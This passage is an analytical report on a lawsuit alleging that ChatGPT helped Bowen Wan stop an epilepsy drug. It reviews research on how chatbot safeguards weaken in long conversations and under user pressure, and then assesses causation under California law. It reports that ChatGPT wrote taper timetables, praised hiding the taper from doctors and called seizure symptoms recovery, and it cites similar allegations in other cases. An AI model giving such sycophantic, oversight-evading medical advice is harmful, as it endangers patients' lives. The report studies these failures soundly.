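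Wan was in a hurry because of her visa. An American engineer with the same fears could have lived on savings or taken simpler work while her neurologist spent several months trying a small reduction or another drug. Wan believed she had until the middle of February. Doctors also seemed like an obstacle to her, because they would take longer than that to change her medicine.

Wan's dislike of side effects and distrust of doctors explain how she went about seeking a lower dose. Both were present in May 2025, when she wanted to take less of an antidepressant than Poolos thought useful and considered hiding it. Her father said she had changed how she took other medicines too. She also had trouble finding words in Wu, which she would not have needed for a job in Seattle. She would have had reasons to want a lower dose even if Amazon had kept her on.

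She still had some trust in her doctors. She had asked Poolos for a change in 2025 and received one, and she kept her appointment on January 29. She may have found it easier to accept doctors' help than their disagreement.

Rob Horne and colleagues pooled 94 studies with more than 25,000 patients in *Understanding Patients' Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions* (2013). People were more likely to take a medicine as prescribed if they felt a strong need for it, and less likely if they had strong concerns about it. Wan had long had concerns about her medication, and the layoff made them urgent in a new way. Her seizures should have kept her sense of need strong, especially once they began to return.

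Wan's worries about work do not explain why she stayed off lamotrigine in February. By then she was reading badly, speaking slowly and losing stretches of time, so anyone concerned only with the interviews would have wanted to resume the drug. Wan did ask about resuming it. Her dislike of the drug may have made her readier to accept the answer she got, but that answer came from ChatGPT, which had for weeks described her returning symptoms as signs of recovery.

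## Why chatbots can become less cautious with heavy users

ChatGPT told Bowen Wan more than once to talk to her doctor, but also praised her for withholding information from a doctor. Her heavy use may help explain this. She received many more replies than most people, some of her conversations ran for hours, and by 2026 ChatGPT had three years of text about her to draw on. Her parents' lawyers also point to her frequent use of Chinese as a possible cause.

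OpenAI gives everyone who uses a particular version of GPT-4o the same model, and the model did not retrain itself on her messages. Its answers to one person therefore change because of chance, updates, or differences in the text it is given.

### More replies, more chances of a bad one

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can bring a careful answer one day and a careless one the next. Suppose every reply has the same probability *p* of being unsafe, and no reply affects any other. The probability of at least one unsafe reply among *n* is then:

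1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that a single reply is safe. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* replies are safe.

The table compares 25 replies, roughly what an average user received in a week in July 2025, with 1,500, roughly what Wan received in a week. The risks per reply are illustrative because nobody has published the true rate for GPT-4o.

| Chance that one reply is unsafe | At least one in 25 replies | At least one in 1,500 replies |
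|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 22% | almost 100% |

If 0.1% of replies were unsafe, Wan would have received at least one in most weeks. An average user would take a little over a year to face the same risk that she faced in one week.

Neither of the formula's assumptions holds in real conversations. The risk depends heavily on the subject. A question about stopping an epilepsy drug is much more likely to produce a deadly answer than a question about an insurance form. Most of Wan's messages may have carried almost no risk.

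Replies in the same conversation also affect one another. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations, each with three user messages. In the first message, the user described a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, said they planned to treat it without a doctor and asked about medicines. The next two messages asked follow-up questions with the same aim. An automated judge labelled the replies, and two doctors checked the labels on a sample of 400 conversations. A reply counted as unsafe if it helped with the plan, for example by naming a drug or a dose, even if it also contained a warning.

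The models gave unsafe answers to 26.4% of first messages, 63.0% of second messages and 53.1% of third messages. If the answers had been independent, about 87% of the conversations would have included at least one unsafe answer, but only 71.6% did. Unsafe answers were therefore concentrated in fewer conversations, which often had more than one. Differences between the models account for part of this, though the results for GPT-5.4 alone show the same pattern (88% expected, 74.2% observed). Some scenarios were also harder than others.

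Wan's case also shows clustering. If each of the 158 worries that the Times counted had carried an independent 0.1% risk of an unsafe answer, the chance of five or more unsafe answers would be less than one in a million. Yet the press and the complaint describe at least five replies that explained away possible seizures. Either the risk in those conversations was far above 0.1%, or one bad reply made the next more likely, or both. Heavy use gave her more chances of a bad answer, but random errors spread across 270,000 messages would not produce a run of similar answers on one subject.

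### How long conversations weaken safeguards

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the context, which includes OpenAI's instructions, any stored memories, and what both the user and ChatGPT have already written in the conversation. If the conversation already contains a dose timetable and hours of discussion about improving it, a revised timetable is a much more natural continuation than a refusal.

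Safety training is supposed to make the model change course anyway when a request is dangerous. But companies probably do much of this training on short exchanges, because they are easier to write and check. A conversation of several hundred messages looks very different from those examples, so the trained caution may carry over poorly.

Early warnings can also disappear, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and older messages drop out when a conversation outgrows it. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs, allege in their own lawsuit against OpenAI that warnings and refusals fell outside the window, leaving the model to build on more recent messages.

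In 2025, OpenAI's standard paid plan had a context window of about 32,000 tokens. If one of Wan's messages and its reply together took 450 tokens, the window would have held about 70 exchanges, or a third of her daily average. A warning from early in the evening could have dropped out of the window by midnight. This estimate depends heavily on her actual plan and the length of her messages.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. The company said it was looking for ways to make safe behaviour carry over from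 one chat to another.

The post is about suicide and mental distress, not medication, and it gives no failure rates. But OpenAI published it nearly five months before Wan began her taper, while GPT-4o was still available, so the company already knew that ChatGPT could give a safe answer at first and an unsafe one later.

Experiments by Jamil and Schmitt confirm this for medical questions. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. The share of unsafe replies varied widely with the wording of the first follow-up, even though the user had not given up the plan in any of these cases. It was 79.9% when the user asked what other people in the same situation take, 75.5% when the user presented the question as a wish to learn, and 21.5% when the user asked about getting the drug from a pharmacy.

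However, 87% of those failures came at the second message, so a person does not need to be a heavy user to encounter them. The unsafe share fell slightly at the third message, and about a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second had returned to safe advice by then, so caution does not decline steadily as a conversation gets longer. Heavy users may encounter this failure more often mainly because they ask more follow-up questions.

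Answers also get worse during conversations in which nobody asks for anything dangerous. *ThReadMed-QA*, a test from March 2026, compares models' answers with those doctors gave to the public's questions in 2,437 threads on a Reddit forum. By the third answer, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its initial score and Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had lost 27.5%. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not how often a patient would have come to harm.

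*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models hold less firmly to their first answer when a user keeps raising alternatives, and become worse at recognising the correct explanation when the user suggests it. These findings look especially relevant to Wan. She suggested that she might be having seizures, which was probably correct, but ChatGPT steered her towards withdrawal as the explanation.

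Most of these tests stop after three to five messages, and Wan's conversations were far longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) covers much longer chats. Safety fell to as low as 15% in the longest of them, but the simulated users were trying to break the model's rules.

In the January discussion that 凤凰网 describes, ChatGPT's replies to Wan became less cautious over several hours. The length of the conversation may not have been the reason, because Wan was also pressing for new timetables and saying she distrusted doctors. Someone with the full chat logs could test whether length mattered by checking how ChatGPT answered medical questions late in long chats where she had not pushed for anything.

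### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from the way companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot so its replies score well with that model.

People like replies that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of people's choices between replies and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Training on these choices rewards accuracy and politeness, but also some agreement for its own sake.

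OpenAI pushed this too far with an update to GPT-4o that it released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. It explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and people in a trial seemed to like it. According to PPC Land, the Nelson complaint cites OpenAI's later concession that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

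The episode shows how easily approval ratings can make a chatbot flatter its users. But that update was in use for only a few days, so other versions of GPT-4o wrote the replies about Wan's antidepressant and her taper.

Other versions of GPT-4o were also very compliant. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Shan Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with absurd medical requests. One was for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects, although the two are the same drug. GPT-4o could match the brand names to the generic ones, yet it wrote the misleading note every time. It refused most of the requests when the researchers told it to recall the facts first and said it could refuse.

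Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds a dangerous medical belief and presses the model to accept it. They ran these on 20 models, each under four sets of instructions. The table shows how often the replies supported the belief.

| The user's message | Replies that supported the dangerous belief |
|---|---|
| Describes the situation and the belief | 5.9% |
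| Argues from personal experience | 58.5% |
| Mentions friends or relatives who agree | 39.0% |
| Cites an article, video or post | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The fall in unsafe replies at the third message is misleading, because 46.3% of replies there were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. The largest increase came when users first described their own experience. Most of the models had given safe advice just before that, so they had the medical knowledge. Many unsafe replies contained a warning, followed by conditional permission to go ahead.

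Wan's years of personal experience with epilepsy drugs were useful information for a doctor, but they could also have led a model to treat her theory about lamotrigine as settled. Although a patient knows best how a drug makes her feel, she is a poor judge of whether it is safe to stop taking it.

Simple agreement does not explain everything ChatGPT wrote to her. It fits the January exchange well, when she proposed a lower dose and ChatGPT endorsed the idea. By February she was full of doubts and asked whether to take the drug again. A model that only echoed her would have repeated those doubts and might have told her to resume it.

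Some of Wan's doubts invited reassurance. The day after her seizure during a phone call with her father, she asked in Chinese whether the problem was perhaps not so serious, and ChatGPT told her not to worry so much about her health, according to ИноСМИ. Agreeing with what she hoped was true was also a kind of sycophancy. By then, the context probably held many earlier replies in favour of the plan, so defending it was consistent with ChatGPT's own text. The replies in the public record look sycophantic, but the earlier conversation probably influenced them along with a tendency to agree with Wan.

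### What memory adds

Stored memories let a chatbot adapt to a person from the first message of a new chat. ChatGPT can save facts about a user, and in April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature to draw on past conversations as well. The system adds some of this material to the context before the model writes its reply. Heavy users supply far more of it than occasional users do.

Memory could make a chatbot's medical advice safer or less cautious. A record of severe epilepsy and several failed drugs is good reason to treat a blackout as an emergency. But the same record might also show that the user wants a clear mind, dislikes side effects and distrusts doctors, and a model that has learned to please people may give those preferences more weight than the diagnosis.

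Jain and Park (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this material. The largest increases came with memory profiles, which summarise what a chatbot has stored about a user, and reached 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was artificial, so part of the effect may come from having more text in the context. The models mirrored a user's opinions more only when they could infer those opinions from the material.

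A profile could do this in at least two ways. A model might agree because the profile fits the person asking, or because a personal, sociable conversation came before the question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates the two using invented users. It varies whether the profile matches the person asking and whether the earlier chats are personal or purely analytical. Wan's situation combined both, since ChatGPT had a long record of her life and she had told it she was starting to see it as a friend.

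In May 2025, ChatGPT told her that secretly taking a lower dose was common "especially for patients like you, who are highly cognitively sensitive", according to Harrison Dupré, citing the Times. This turned her worry about thinking clearly into a medical-sounding reason to make an exception for her. The phrase could have come from a stored memory or from something she had typed minutes earlier, and the published excerpts do not show whether she had memory switched on. They show that ChatGPT personalised its advice, but not that memory made the advice worse. OpenAI could settle this by releasing the saved memories and settings from her account.

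### Whether writing in Chinese mattered

The complaint argues that writing in Chinese may have made ChatGPT less likely to refuse to give medical advice, 凤凰网 reports. This is plausible because models learn to refuse from examples and human ratings, and American companies have probably collected many more of these in English than in any other language. The model has to apply what it learned in English to Chinese, and it may refuse less reliably as a result. Filters that check a model's replies could also work less well in Chinese.

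*HealMed* (2026), the best available comparison for GPT-4o, does not show this gap. It reports how often four commercial models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English and 0.25% (one in 400) in Chinese. It refused more often in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). GPT-5.4 refused none in English or Chinese.

These results count against the complaint's claim for ordinary medical questions, because a model that never refuses in English cannot refuse less often in Chinese. They provide little evidence about dangerous questions. A model should answer someone who asks how a drug works, but Wan asked for help in giving up a drug that was keeping her seizures down, and a gap between languages might appear only for requests like that.

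Tests of dangerous requests give the lawyers more support. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards against users trying to get around a model's rules were generally weaker outside English. In Mandarin, the models gave warnings but sometimes added partial instructions for something harmful. Wan's January conversation contained a similar mixture, but so did the replies in Jamil and Schmitt's tests, so it is not unique to Chinese.

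Some models also stay safe in conversations that aren't in English. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese, using conversations designed to draw them into breaching medical ethics. GPT-5 and Claude stayed safe throughout, but models built for medicine became less safe in later turns.

Other lawsuits weaken the language theory further. Adam Raine and Sam Nelson wrote to ChatGPT in English, and their parents also allege that it gave dangerous help after many exchanges. This kind of failure does not require Chinese, though writing in Chinese could have made it more likely.

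Some of the harmful reassurance Wan received was in Chinese, but the record does not show that she would have received better advice in English. Cara reports that Wan's logs contain messages in both languages, so researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers to similar questions in each. They could also translate her messages about the taper and give GPT-4o the originals and the translations many times, if OpenAI made the version Wan used available.

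### Whether newer models do better

Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, asking for missing background and giving clear next steps, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's figures support a general improvement, but they concern mental health. In the company's 2025 comparison, an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o in conversations about subjects such as suicide and emotional dependence. OpenAI put the newer model's reliability above 95% even in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 of the replies.

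Halving the share of unsafe replies helps all users, but it cuts a heavy user's chance of receiving at least one by less than half. In the illustrative calculation, reducing the risk per reply from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers that chance from 78% to 53% for someone who receives 1,500 replies, and from 2.5% to 1.2% for someone who receives 25.

Independent tests of medication advice are much less encouraging. These are the results for all eight models in the study by Jamil and Schmitt.

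| Model | First reply unsafe | At least one of three replies unsafe | Turned unsafe after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
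| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-4o, gave a safe first answer about four times in five, but it gave practical help with the plan at some point in nearly three-quarters of the conversations. First answers are a poor guide to later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers were safer than GPT-5.4 Mini's, but it then stopped answering safely in almost every conversation.

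The rates would differ in ChatGPT. Jamil and Schmitt sent their questions to the models directly, without the instructions and some of the checks that OpenAI may add in its app. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could. Their definition of unsafe is strict, since it includes naming the usual drug for an infection. Their users also wanted to start a medicine without a doctor, whereas Wan wanted to stop one.

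OpenAI did better in Joy and Farhan's study, where its GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe agreement of all 20 models, at 21.9% of replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also a recent model, reached 66.1%, so newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.4 Mini still supported the dangerous belief at least once in 50.3% of its conversations, and one such reply may be enough for a patient looking for permission.

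Instructions can reduce the problem. When Joy and Farhan told the models not to be sycophantic, unsafe agreement fell from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies under their plainest prompt. Letting models reason at length before answering helped three of the four models tested and made the fourth worse. Across all 20 models, results were worst in conversations about whether symptoms needed medical care, 91% of which included at least one reply that supported the dangerous belief. Wan most needed good advice on that question in February.

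In May 2026, three months after Wan's death, OpenAI continued its work on long conversations by announcing updates to help ChatGPT notice danger that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). That aim closely fits her case, because each of her symptoms could seem minor alone but together they were alarming. However, the announcement deals mainly with people in distress, and Wan often wrote about her symptoms calmly.

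She probably already had access to a better model. GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and OpenAI said at the time that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Paying users could still select GPT-4o, and the people most attached to an older model are likely to be the last to benefit from a safer one. If she used GPT-4o for the taper, she had probably chosen to stay with it.

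OpenAI's claim of improvement is therefore credible for mental health but unproven for decisions about medication. None of the medication tests used the same conversations for GPT-4o and its successors, so they cannot show how much has changed. OpenAI has also released models newer than those in these studies. A fair test would use long conversations with a patient who wants to stop a prescribed drug and reports new symptoms along the way. It would count how often each model told her to get help that day.

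## What the parents, OpenAI and the law say about cause

To win damages, Bowen Wan's parents must show that ChatGPT gave her bad advice, that she probably would not have stopped taking lamotrigine without ChatGPT, and that stopping it probably killed her. OpenAI can dispute the last two points by citing her illness and the pressure she was under.

### The parents' case

凤凰网 reports that Wan's parents decided to sue after finding her conversations with ChatGPT on her phone while settling her affairs. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of putting user engagement ahead of safeguards. They also allege that ChatGPT treated doctors as obstacles she had to get around.

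The licensing claim rests mainly on the dose schedule. California makes it a crime to diagnose or treat patients without a medical licence. General information about lamotrigine would not count as treatment, but a timetable for one patient, revised over hours of conversation, looks much more like treatment. According to WPXI, the parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that ChatGPT only filled in the details of a plan Wan had already chosen.

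Even if the parents proved unlicensed practice, they would still have to prove that it caused her death, by showing that competent advice would have kept her alive. Her specialist has said he would not have considered taking her off the drug, which helps their case.

A newer California law, in force since January 1, 2026, bars AI systems from implying that their medical advice comes from a licensed human. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, base one of their claims on a law of this kind. Wan's taper began 15 days after the California law took effect, but ChatGPT never poses as a doctor in the published excerpts, so the law may not apply to her case.

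The allegation about doctors is more useful for judging cause because it concerns a specific event, the appointment on January 29. If Wan would have disclosed the taper without ChatGPT's advice, that advice took away a good chance of her being stopped in time.

The family's lawyer told KIRO that the model used what people told it to present itself as a "comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide". Other families made a similar argument in a 2025 petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re* (2026). They blamed ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its human-like manner, its flattery, and its constant availability, which they said could replace human relationships.

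That description fits how Wan used ChatGPT, but a warm manner alone does not produce a plan to stop a drug. Her parents need to show that the design choices that kept her talking also made ChatGPT approve the taper. Sycophancy is the best candidate explanation because it could have done both.

### The Model Spec dispute

The parents argue that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, reveals the company's priorities. They say it treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule, but caution about medical advice as only a default that users can override.

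The first edition, which OpenAI published in May 2024, days before it released GPT-4o, supports them. It separated rules from defaults. Respecting creators' rights was a rule, while medical advice came under a default about being helpful "without overstepping". That default told the model to give information but not professional advice, and to suggest seeing a professional where appropriate. OpenAI wrote that defaults left final control to developers and users.

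In February 2025, OpenAI replaced this division with ranked levels of authority. Copyright stayed at the level only OpenAI can change. The guidance on medical, legal and financial advice seems to sit at the developer level, so a company building an app on the model could change it but a person typing into ChatGPT could not. If so, the parents' description fits the 2024 edition better than the 2025 one.

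The later text could still help the parents, perhaps more than their original argument does. Under that text, models were not supposed to be sycophantic, and ordinary users could not switch off caution about medical advice. By that standard, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules when it wrote Wan a dosing timetable and praised her for avoiding a blood test.

The contrast with copyright has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the ranking determines who may change an instruction, not how serious OpenAI considers the harm. A hospital may have good reason to let a model discuss doses with its nurses, while few customers have a legitimate need for pirated novels. Second, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Spec in that form to train models, so the document is poor evidence of what GPT-4o had learned. Training records would show that more directly.

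The copyright rule is probably most useful for showing that a safer design was possible. Under one of California's tests for a defective product, plaintiffs first show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and jurors can consider whether a safer alternative was practical. The rule is evidence that OpenAI was willing to write refusals that users could not override by persuasion. A similar rule against scheduling the withdrawal of a seizure drug without the prescriber's involvement would have affected very few conversations.

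### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has answered only through its spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He said that the version Wan used is no longer available and that newer models handle urgent situations better. He also said that the company keeps evaluating harmful answers and works with clinicians to test its models. According to 凤凰网, he also said that ChatGPT cannot replace medical care but can help people understand health information, deal with insurers and prepare for appointments.

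Bloomberg Law reports that in May 2026 a spokesperson responded to the Nelson suit in much the same way and added that the conversations took place on "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". Neither statement addresses whether the advice contributed to a death.

GPT-4o's age does little to weaken the parents' claim for damages, because OpenAI was still offering the model throughout the taper. It matters more to their request for a court order changing ChatGPT's safeguards, because a judge has less reason to intervene if current models no longer give such advice. However, the tests of newer models on medication questions are not reassuring.

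Improvements in later models could even help the parents. California generally bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this bar does not apply to strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. The parents could also point out that OpenAI already offered GPT-5 when the taper began.

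By early December 2026, no news report had described a formal answer by OpenAI to the parents' complaint or a ruling on it.

### How California law treats several causes

California jurors decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. But conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

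The layoff and ChatGPT's advice can therefore both be legal causes of Wan's death. The layoff does not excuse OpenAI, even if she would never have thought of cutting lamotrigine without it. Whether the advice was a cause depends on what she would have done, with the same layoff, visa and illness, if the chatbot had refused to plan the taper.

The parents must also prove the medical link, normally through expert witnesses, who have to testify that it is more likely than not. Suppose stopping a drug multiplies a patient's risk of death by *R*. Among patients who stop and then die, the share who would otherwise have lived through that period is roughly:

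(*R* − 1) / *R*

This share passes one half when *R* is greater than 2. The sevenfold difference in SUDEP found in the pooled drug trials would make it about 86%. OpenAI's experts would probably dispute that figure because the trials did not test withdrawal.

California courts have refused to award damages in malpractice cases for the loss of a less-than-even chance of survival. That rule could matter for the last days, when ChatGPT told Wan to stay at zero. If the parents relied on that reply alone, they would have to show that restarting the drug or going to hospital would probably have saved her.

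Defendants are responsible only for foreseeable harm, though they need to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. A fatal seizure is an obvious danger when a person with epilepsy stops taking medicine, and the drug's label warns of seizures. OpenAI's publications about health questions and long conversations could help show that it knew of such risks.

A defendant also cannot escape liability because the victim was unusually fragile. Someone who carelessly injures a person with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised. The same rule would apply to Wan's epilepsy. But OpenAI would not have to pay for harm that her epilepsy would have caused anyway.

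Jurors can find that Wan was partly at fault and reduce the damages by her share. This rule, called comparative fault, does not bar a claim even if the victim was mostly to blame. The California Supreme Court adopted it for negligence in 1975 and extended it to strict product liability in 1978.

In an example with invented figures, jurors put 60% of the fault on OpenAI, 30% on Wan and 10% on someone else.

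| | Total loss | What OpenAI could have to pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, such as lost financial support | $1 million | $700,000 | OpenAI can have to cover everyone's share except Wan's |
| Noneconomic, such as lost companionship | $4 million | $2.4 million | OpenAI pays only its own 60% |
| Together | $5 million | $3.1 million | |

Jurors divide fault only among people and organisations that behaved wrongly, so they could not assign 20% to the visa deadline or 30% to epilepsy. They could assign Amazon a share only if it had wronged Wan, and a lawful layoff is not a wrong. Her circumstances can still weaken the proof that ChatGPT caused her death, or change how blameworthy she seems.

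Another California law, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute cause and foreseeability or blame other people, which are the arguments most relevant to Wan's death.

OpenAI might also argue that Washington law should govern parts of the case, because Wan lived and died there. Washington reduces damages for a victim's own fault too, but it generally does not allow punitive damages, which the parents are seeking.

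### How each side could use her circumstances

In the complaint, the parents say Wan wanted to cut her dose because of the layoff and job interviews. The other arguments in this table are analysis, and neither side is known to have made them.

| Circumstance | How the parents could use it | How OpenAI could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The layoff | She told ChatGPT why she wanted a lower dose, so it could have suggested safer ways to prepare for interviews | She had a strong reason of her own and would have cut the drug anyway |
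| The visa deadline | It left her less able to wait for a doctor and more dependent on a quick answer | The government and her employer created the pressure, and OpenAI could not remove it |
| Severe epilepsy | ChatGPT had the information that made the plan so dangerous | She could have died of SUDEP on her full dose, and a shorter life expectancy would reduce the damages |
| Earlier changes to her medicines | In 2025 ChatGPT approved of her hiding a lower dose, which encouraged the habit | Her father says she had changed how she took other drugs, so she did not need a chatbot to do it |
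| Her father's plea | ChatGPT's reassurance outweighed the one person arguing against the taper | She heard the right advice from someone she trusted and rejected it |

Her history with medicines is OpenAI's strongest evidence on cause because it suggests that she might have reduced lamotrigine on her own. The evidence is stronger if she changed doses before she opened a ChatGPT account in 2023. But she seems to have changed earlier drugs when they caused trouble or did not work, and lamotrigine was working. Someone who halves a disappointing drug for a few days may still be unwilling to stop taking one that works.

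Her repeated doubts about the taper suggest that she was still open to persuasion, which helps the parents' case. OpenAI could answer that her doubts show she knew the risk and that she chose to go on. That argument supports reducing damages better than it supports denying that ChatGPT influenced her.

The company could also point to her profession. A machine-learning engineer would probably have known that language models can sound certain when they are wrong, and jurors might expect her to be more sceptical than most users. But by February her symptoms included confusion and gaps in awareness, and a person in that state would struggle to check an answer. Jurors could therefore blame her more for starting the taper than for failing to stop it.

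The visa argument is weaker for OpenAI than it looks. Greater pressure made her more likely to act even without ChatGPT, but it also made it more foreseeable that she would follow an answer promising results in time.

### Medical advice without a job or visa deadline

Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave them or their relatives dangerous medical advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after surviving blood clots in both lungs. He says he had six weeks of serious symptoms that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrongly attributed to something else. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he alleges that it coached him against going to hospital, appealed to his religious beliefs, and encouraged him to withdraw from friends, family and doctors.

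Winters also lost his job, but he says his illness caused this, so it cannot explain why he relied on ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he too accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Unlike Wan, he can testify about what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to see a doctor.

Sam Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems. His parents allege that it at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but that an updated model began coaching him on drug use in 2024. He died on May 31, 2025, from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, his parents' lawyers say that ChatGPT had recommended mixing Xanax and kratom that day and failed to recognise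 signs that he was dying. The published accounts of his case mention no job loss or immigration problem.

| | Wan | Winters | Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged advice | Stop a seizure drug | Stay away from hospital | Combine dangerous drugs |
| Job or visa pressure beforehand | Both | None reported | None reported |
| Alleged response to symptoms | Described them as recovery | Blamed them on something else | Missed signs that he was dying |
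| Result | Death | Survived with serious illness | Death |

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT could give dangerous medical advice to people who were under no pressure from an employer or a visa. Wan's layoff would then explain what she asked for and when, but not why ChatGPT provided it. Nelson's case is especially informative because he allegedly got refusals before a change of model and help after it. His interest in drugs may also have grown over that time, so the change of model may not be the only reason he got help.

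The three cases resemble each other partly because the Social Media Victims Law Center is involved in all of them, and lawyers choose clients whose stories fit claims they already know how to make. Three cases also cannot show how often ChatGPT gives such advice, or whether people under pressure are more likely to follow it.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, citing dangerous medical advice among other harms, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly claim that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe, so they may not have to prove what caused any one person's death.

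### What OpenAI argued in the Raine case

OpenAI's defence against the parents of Adam Raine is the best guide to what it may say about Wan. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT gave the 16-year-old information about suicide and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. He mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI first responded by offering sympathy and saying it was reviewing the filing.

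The company filed a fuller answer in November 2025, which NBC News and other outlets reported. It denied causing his death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms of use that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred its use for self-harm. The company said he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had told ChatGPT about raising the dose of a medicine known to increase suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

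Much of this could come up again in Wan's case. OpenAI could cite her long illness, the changes she made to other medicines, and the replies that told her to consult a doctor. Its terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and since October 2025 its usage policies have prohibited tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, so OpenAI could argue that she broke its rules. Her parents could answer that ChatGPT itself spent hours producing the advice that the policies prohibited.

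OpenAI would have difficulty arguing misuse on these facts. In a California product case, misuse defeats the claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Asking about medicine is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and OpenAI promotes it.

ChatGPT's replies recommending a doctor are also weaker evidence for OpenAI than the referrals the company cites in Raine's case, because ChatGPT advised Wan to hide the taper from the doctor she saw.

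California courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and a death. Wan's parents avoid this difficulty, which the Raines face, because nothing in the coverage suggests that Wan meant to die. She was trying to keep her career and her home in the United States.

Section 230 may not help OpenAI much either, because ChatGPT, not a third party, wrote the timetables. Courts have not yet settled how the law applies to AI-generated text.

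### The coordinated proceeding

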